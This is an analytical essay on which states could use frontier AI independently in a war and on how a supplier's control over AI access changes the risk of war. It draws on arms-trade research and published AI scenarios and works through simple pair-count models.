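China belongs on the list of countries that build frontier models, because no foreign government can stop it from training its next model on the chips it has. Its place is slightly doubtful, though. Its best published model was about three months behind the best American model in early December, and only the United States would qualify if the list were limited to makers of the very best models. China also depends on foreign chips for much of its computing power.

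The third rule is the hardest to apply, because running one copy of a good model takes little hardware. GLM-5.3 fits on a single server with eight H100s, so without a minimum size nearly every government and some armed groups would qualify. A minimum of 1,000 chips under the state's own control would exclude most of them. Britain's public supercomputer and Japan's ABCI 3.0 would meet that minimum, but not one of 10,000 chips. That could soon change for Japan, where Noetra, a project to build AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings.

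France is the only client state that clearly qualifies as an independent actor, because its armed forces have already made their preparations. The armed forces of Britain, India, Japan and South Korea may not have. South Korea's skill in building models matters less here than it might seem, because a state can qualify with a model that someone else built. Brookings cites a South Korean government count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

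The possible members are uncertain for different reasons:

- Germany's isolated military machines aren't due to be working until the end of 2027.
- Israel has excellent engineers, although its signals intelligence service has relied on American clouds.
- The UAE and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and some chips of their own, but it isn't clear how many they could run without American companies.
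- Russia has been fighting in Ukraine since 2022 without lawful access to American AI chips. It could run Chinese open-weight models on chips that it bought earlier or smuggled in, but outsiders don't know how many it has.

Under the last rule, one government can change the count in an evening. On 12 June 2026 the number of states with access to Mythos 5 fell to zero, and two weeks later it was one, the United States. The rule is reasonable for counting users of frontier AI, but the count is very weak evidence of independence.

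A forecaster could give each state a probability of being an independent actor instead of a strict yes or no. If the three clear cases are given 100 per cent, the four probable ones 70 per cent and the five possible ones 30 per cent, the expected number is 7.3. These probabilities are only illustrative, but an estimate of about seven reflects the uncertainty better than three or twelve.

### How published forecasts treat client states

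None of the scenarios and forecasts below gives a rule for deciding which states count as independent military actors. Most put states into groups and leave readers to infer the rule.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It defines AI middle powers as advanced economies outside the two jurisdictions where developers build frontier models. The test is clear, but the paper uses it to compare regulation, not military power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, names the United States and China as the primary actors and would let other states join its governing council if they had "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". By that standard, the Netherlands might get a seat because of its lithography machines,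 even though it couldn't use frontier AI in a war that the United States opposed.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in effect counts two actors. American companies have 70 per cent of the world's computing power, China has 10 per cent and everyone else has the remaining fifth, but no other state has a comparable AI programme. Britain's agreement covers only the models that the leading American company releases, so Britain doesn't know about the company's best ones. Washington later gives its closest intelligence partners limited remote access to one model. When the allies discover how much they have missed, they hold summits and demand a pause, but they have no independent AI to fall back on.

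This treatment makes sense at the speed the scenario assumes. By June 2027 in the scenario, AI systems do so much of the research that progress is about five times as fast as before. A model six months behind would then be as outdated as one two and a half years behind at the earlier pace. A stored model that was good enough for a short war in 2026 might be useless by then.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches a similar result by assuming that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who wins. It separates superpowers from middle powers and calls a middle power's decision to back one superpower the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the client has no protection against the patron. The model applies only if AI automates most AI research, and the paper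 describes the outcome as harder to predict if progress levels off before then.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* also argues that middle powers will never catch up if model development keeps needing colossal resources and AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly. The main disagreement about whether to count client states as independent actors is therefore partly about how fast AI will progress.

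*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes doctrines that imply very different numbers of independent actors. The dominance doctrine, in which the first state to build superintelligence overpowers everyone else, leaves only one. Under the replacement doctrine, AI automates a great deal of work but never enables one state to prevail over all the others. Client states could remain military actors much as they are now, with AI as one capability among many.

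*Plausible tomorrow 3 white flag festival surrender to the AI gods*, a scenario from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, also has only two AI powers, and that outcome doesn't depend on superintelligence. It assumes that open-source models are available but far worse than closed ones. In the scenario, China uses software updates in 2029 to take control of Russia's automated industries, and power grids stop working in regions that resist. This illustrates how a nuclear power could become a client, but the assumption about open models differs from the evidence of 2026, when the best open models were usually three to eight months behind closed ones.

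*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves more room for other states. It proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and "small pariah states", and recommends a "multipolar regime with responsible states" for AI models that could serve as weapons. It doesn't explain how many states would count as responsible, or whether a state that got its models from an American company would count separately. It does discuss supplier control over drones. Many states rely on Chinese drone parts, and it warns that China could withhold them at a critical moment.

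Some forecasts include a new producer. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a single EU country's leading AI company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders within a year. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies face dependency or weakness alone but could challenge the leaders if they combined their resources. A joint project would make independent actors harder to count, because five partners that each held a copy of the shared model could act independently of one another in a short war.

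Forecasters can also disagree about a single state because they have different situations in mind. Chatham House calls the UAE a valued US partner and "not a vassal state", since it used its money and energy to bargain for good terms. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* would probably class the same arrangement as a Vassal's Wager, because the paper models what the client could do if its patron turned against it, while Chatham House is describing a peacetime negotiation.

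## What supplier control does to the risk of war

The number of possible wars grows quickly with the number of independent powers, from one pair of possible enemies among two powers to 28 pairs among eight. The expected number of states that could run near-frontier AI throughout a war in late 2026 is close to eight, but only the United States and China build frontier models. If the other six can fight with decisive AI only with a supplier's consent, the number of dangerous pairs depends on how often suppliers give it.

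### Pairs of possible enemies

The 28 pairs comprise one between the two producers, twelve between a producer and a client, and fifteen between two clients. Let c be the chance that a client gets its supplier's consent to a war, and assume that each client's chance is independent of the others'. The expected number of pairs in which both states could fight with decisive AI is then

1 + 12c + 15c²

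But a war needs only one state to start it. The producers need nobody's consent, so at least one side could attack in each of the 13 pairs that include a producer. The expected number of pairs in which at least one side could attack is

13 + 15(1 − (1 − c)²)

| Chance of consent | Both sides could fight with decisive AI | At least one side could |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 13 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 19.6 |
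| 50% | 10.8 | 24.3 |
| 75% | 18.4 | 27.1 |
| 90% | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| 100% | 28 | 28 |

These numbers are only an illustration. They leave out alliances, which prevent some wars and spread others, and wars that states start without AI, which include nearly every war so far. They also include pairs that have no quarrel, such as France and Japan. The first formula counts six pairs in which a supplier would have to consent to a war against itself. Removing those pairs subtracts 6c from the total, which lowers it from 10.8 to 7.8 if the chance of consent is 50%.

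The table gives a rough test of whether supplier control lowers the risk of war. Compared with eight fully independent powers, an even chance of supplier consent cuts the number of pairs in which both sides could fight by a factor of 2.6. Dependence would therefore have to make each remaining pair more than 2.6 times as likely to go to war to raise the overall risk of war. By the second count, an increase of about 15 per cent would be enough.

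### How suppliers restrain clients

A supplier can restrain a client by threatening to withdraw what the client needs to fight. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) treats this kind of restraint as the counterpart of deterrence, because the state threatens to withhold military support from an ally rather than to use force against an opponent. In June 1964 President Johnson told Turkey that it did not have American consent to use American-supplied weapons in an invasion of Cyprus, and Turkey called off the invasion. Turkey did invade in 1974, and the American arms embargo began only after the fighting had ended. A supplier that served AI over the internet could have cut off access while the troops were still landing.

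A supplier that runs the model remotely may also see signs of a coming attack in the client's requests, and a client that knows this has less to gain from a surprise attack.

Reliable access might also give a client less reason to build its own AI. American officials have long argued, similarly, that allies who trust American protection are less likely to want nuclear weapons. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) tested this with statistics covering many countries and a case study of South Korea, and found that security guarantees significantly reduced recipients' tendency to pursue nuclear weapons. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) agrees that guarantees have mostly worked, but notes that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons despite having them.

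South Korea's history supports both sides of the argument. It began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. It then gave up a planned French reprocessing plant under American pressure, which worked partly because Seoul still needed American protection.

AI access is a weaker reassurance than a nuclear guarantee. The United States made its guarantees credible by stationing thousands of troops on allied soil and letting NATO allies take part in nuclear planning, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). A contract for AI services doesn't commit the supplier to defend anyone. Governments also want their own AI for economic reasons. Reliable supply may slow national programmes a little, but they multiplied after 2023 even though most of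 these governments could already buy American models.

A supplier must also decide how much independence it wants its allies to have. Blankenship (2024) warns that allies who can do more for their own defence can more easily defy Washington. If the United States encourages allies to run their own military AI to share the burden of defence, it gives up some of its ability to restrain them.

### How supplier control can add danger

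A client that expects to lose its AI soon may prefer to fight before that happens. Suppose a client and its neighbour dispute territory worth 100 to the client, and a war would cost the client 20. The client would win 70 per cent of the time with its supplier's model and 40 per cent without. If peaceful settlements roughly reflect what each side could win by fighting, the client can expect 70 from negotiation while it has the model and 40 afterwards.

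Fighting now is worth 70 − 20, or 50. If x is the chance that a cut-off comes before a lasting settlement, waiting is worth 70 − 30x, which is less than 50 once x exceeds two-thirds. More generally, the client gains by fighting when

x(p − q)V > K

where p and q are its chances of winning with and without the model, V is the value of the territory and K is the cost of the war.

The neighbour could offer a generous deal today but couldn't credibly promise to honour it after the client had lost its model. In 1995, James Fearon proposed this commitment problem as a cause of war. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have blamed wars on shifts in power.

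A client has an incentive to attack early if it expects to lose access whatever it does, for example because its licence will expire or because the supplier might withdraw the service for its own domestic reasons. If the supplier would stop the service only in response to an attack, the client has no reason to hurry. To have an incentive to attack early, the client must also expect to gain most of what it wants before the supplier reacts.

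Japan in 1941 is the best-known example of a cut-off that hastened a war. The United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil but stopped that summer, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Japan had at most about two years of reserves, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia. An AI cluster cut off from its supplier would also lose value over time, although a state would find it much harder to capture a new supply of chips than of oil.

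Secret restrictions carry a different risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Similarly, if a supplier secretly replaced a client's model with a weaker one, the client might attack in the belief that it still had the original.

The supplier may also get drawn into its client's war, which Snyder calls entrapment. The opposite fear is abandonment, in which a partner fails to help when needed. Snyder argues that firm support can make an ally more aggressive. He also argues that a firm commitment is better for deterring an adversary, while a vague one gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. An AI supplier that guarantees access to reassure a client likewise gives up some of its power to stop the client's wars.

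Data centres could make entrapment more likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that American troops in allied countries ensured that any large Soviet attack would involve the United States. American engineers in a client's data centre could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Iran has already struck American-owned data centres in the Gulf, and Clancy and Naugle compare such sites to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

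*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a more extreme motive for such attacks. A state that believed a rival's superintelligence would undermine its nuclear deterrent might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished, perhaps using conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of keeping the war limited. The paper considers attacks on the United States, but American data centres in a client state might be more tempting targets, because an attacker could expect a weaker response than if it bombed the United States itself.

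Finally, a cut-off can push a client towards a rival supplier or a programme of its own, as fears about GPS helped to produce Galileo. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) argues that changing arms suppliers is harder than exporters often assume, because the client has to retrain its forces, find new parts and make the new equipment work with the old. It also finds that narrow restrictions are less likely than a full embargo to drive a client away.

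Turkey has responded in both ways. It founded the electronics company Aselsan during the embargo of the 1970s, and in 2017 it agreed to buy Russian air defences. *Arming Strategies and State Behavior* (Jenkins, 2019) reports that Turkish officials that year accused the United States and Germany of secretly delaying arms and spare parts.

In the pair calculation, if a supplier has an even chance of letting its client fight, a client that became fully independent would raise the first count from 10.8 to 13. A client that moved to another supplier would change the count only if the two suppliers differed in how willing they were to let it fight.

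### Evidence from the arms trade

The history of arms sales suggests that suppliers usually consent. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021) compared the eleven largest exporters' deliveries from 2009 to 2018 with the wars their customers fought, and ran statistical tests on data back to 1990. It found no clear case of a major exporter halting sales when a war broke out. Exporters mostly held back only where they had little business to lose, and an established relationship was among the best predictors of further deliveries, whether or not the customer was at war.

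The war in Gaza fits this pattern. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, reports that Israel continued to receive major arms throughout 2021–25, 68 per cent of them from the United States and 31 per cent from Germany. The United States made an exception in March 2025, when it suspended aid and intelligence to Ukraine, but only for about a week.

If AI suppliers behave like arms suppliers, c could be around 90 per cent for established clients. At that level, the need for consent removes about four of the 28 pairs by the first count and almost none by the second. However, these records omit wars that clients never started because they expected a refusal, such as Turkey's planned invasion in 1964, so they understate how much suppliers restrain clients.

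Researchers have also studied when suppliers can change a client's behaviour. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 attempts by the United States to influence other countries through arms between 1950 and 1992, and tested sixteen possible reasons for success or failure. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States offered rewards, tried to change a country's foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government or supplied more of the country's arms. They also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, however, argues from three case studies that arms sales give the United States little leverage.

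A client can also have leverage over its supplier. Paul (1992), in *Influence through Arms Transfers*, calls this reverse influence and describes how Pakistan used it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1980 Pakistan's president dismissed an American aid offer of $400 million as "peanuts". The next year the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion, and Pakistan also obtained F-16s instead of the less advanced fighters Washington first proposed. Pakistan passed American weapons to the Afghan resistance, as Washington wanted, but kept working on nuclear weapons. A supplier is unlikely to use its veto against a client it needs that badly.

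*Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (Kinsella, 1998) is the most direct test of whether dependent states are less aggressive. It covers nine states with long-running rivalries during the Cold War, including Israel, Egypt, India and Pakistan. Kinsella hypothesised that weapons embolden a state, but that dependence on a few suppliers restrains it because those suppliers might stop deliveries in a crisis. Kinsella found evidence of both effects in some of the nine. Realistic changes in arms imports and dependence altered conflict by 5 to 25 per cent of its average level.

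The Cato Institute cites Kinsella as evidence that having several suppliers "drastically" increases the chances of conflict, but those figures do not support so strong a claim. The figures are also well below the 62 per cent fall in dangerous pairs that the first count gives for an even chance of consent. The comparison is loose because Kinsella measured hostile behaviour, not the number of states able to fight.

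Jenkins used a much larger sample of 201 states from 1950 to 2008, and measured how widely each state spread its arms purchases among suppliers and whether it started a militarised dispute. Such a dispute could be anything from a threat of force to a war. Each extra point on a diversity scale of 0 to 400 raised the odds of starting a dispute by 0.6 per cent. A typical difference between states (one standard deviation, or 67 points) raised the odds by about 49 per cent. For a state with a 30 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, that would raise the chance to about 39 per cent.

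This fits the idea that dependence restrains states, but it doesn't prove it. A government that already expects to fight has good reason to find several suppliers first, and Jenkins's own theory is that threatened states do so. The main statistical model also doesn't separately control for how many weapons a state imported, so some of the effect could come from having more weapons. *Dangerous weapons*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Missouri, found that arms imports made states more likely to start disputes, and that having alliances as well made no significant difference.

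The supplier's identity may matter too. Kinsella (1994), in *Conflict in Context*, found that Soviet arms for Egypt and Syria worsened conflict in the Middle East, and that American supplies did not have a similar effect. Using a single value of c for every supplier is therefore probably too simple.

### Applying the evidence to AI

No comparable record exists for AI, since no state is publicly known to have lost access to a frontier model during a war. The arms studies are still useful, but AI differs from arms in several ways that affect how far their results apply.

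A supplier can cut off remotely served AI much faster than an embargo can ground an air force. If Kinsella is right that fear of losing supplies restrains clients, that fear should be stronger when clients use AI over the internet and weaker when they hold the model's weights.

Only two states produce frontier AI, whereas SIPRI identified 66 states that supplied major arms in 2021–25. A state that is refused frontier AI will therefore find it harder to get it elsewhere. But having two producers also recreates the superpower competition that gave Pakistan its leverage. The UAE got better access to chips after it supported the war against Iran, which suggests that clients can still benefit from this competition.

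Clients could change AI models more easily than fighter aircraft. Pilots and mechanics need years to convert to a new type, while a prepared staff might connect its software to another model in days or weeks. A cut-off could therefore push a client towards Chinese models faster than an arms embargo would push it towards Chinese jets. Replacing American chips would be much harder than replacing a model.

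Spreading purchases among American AI companies would give a client little protection, as the Falklands War illustrates. Argentina had several arms suppliers, but Jenkins notes that Britain could still effectively cut off Argentina's supplies of critical munitions and parts. Jenkins therefore questions whether buying from different states within one political bloc is enough.

Sislin's results suggest that a supplier would do better to offer future chips in return for restraint than to threaten a cut-off. This would also avoid the main cause of an early attack, since a client that expects its access to improve has a reason to wait. The client would have to believe the offer, however, and sudden changes such as the June 2026 order make that harder.

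A forecaster should therefore use different values of c for different clients. If three of the six clients could fight a short war on stored weights without anyone's consent, and the other three needed their suppliers' consent and had an even chance of getting it, both sides could fight in about 18 pairs. That is almost the same number as if all six depended on their suppliers and had a 75 per cent chance of consent.
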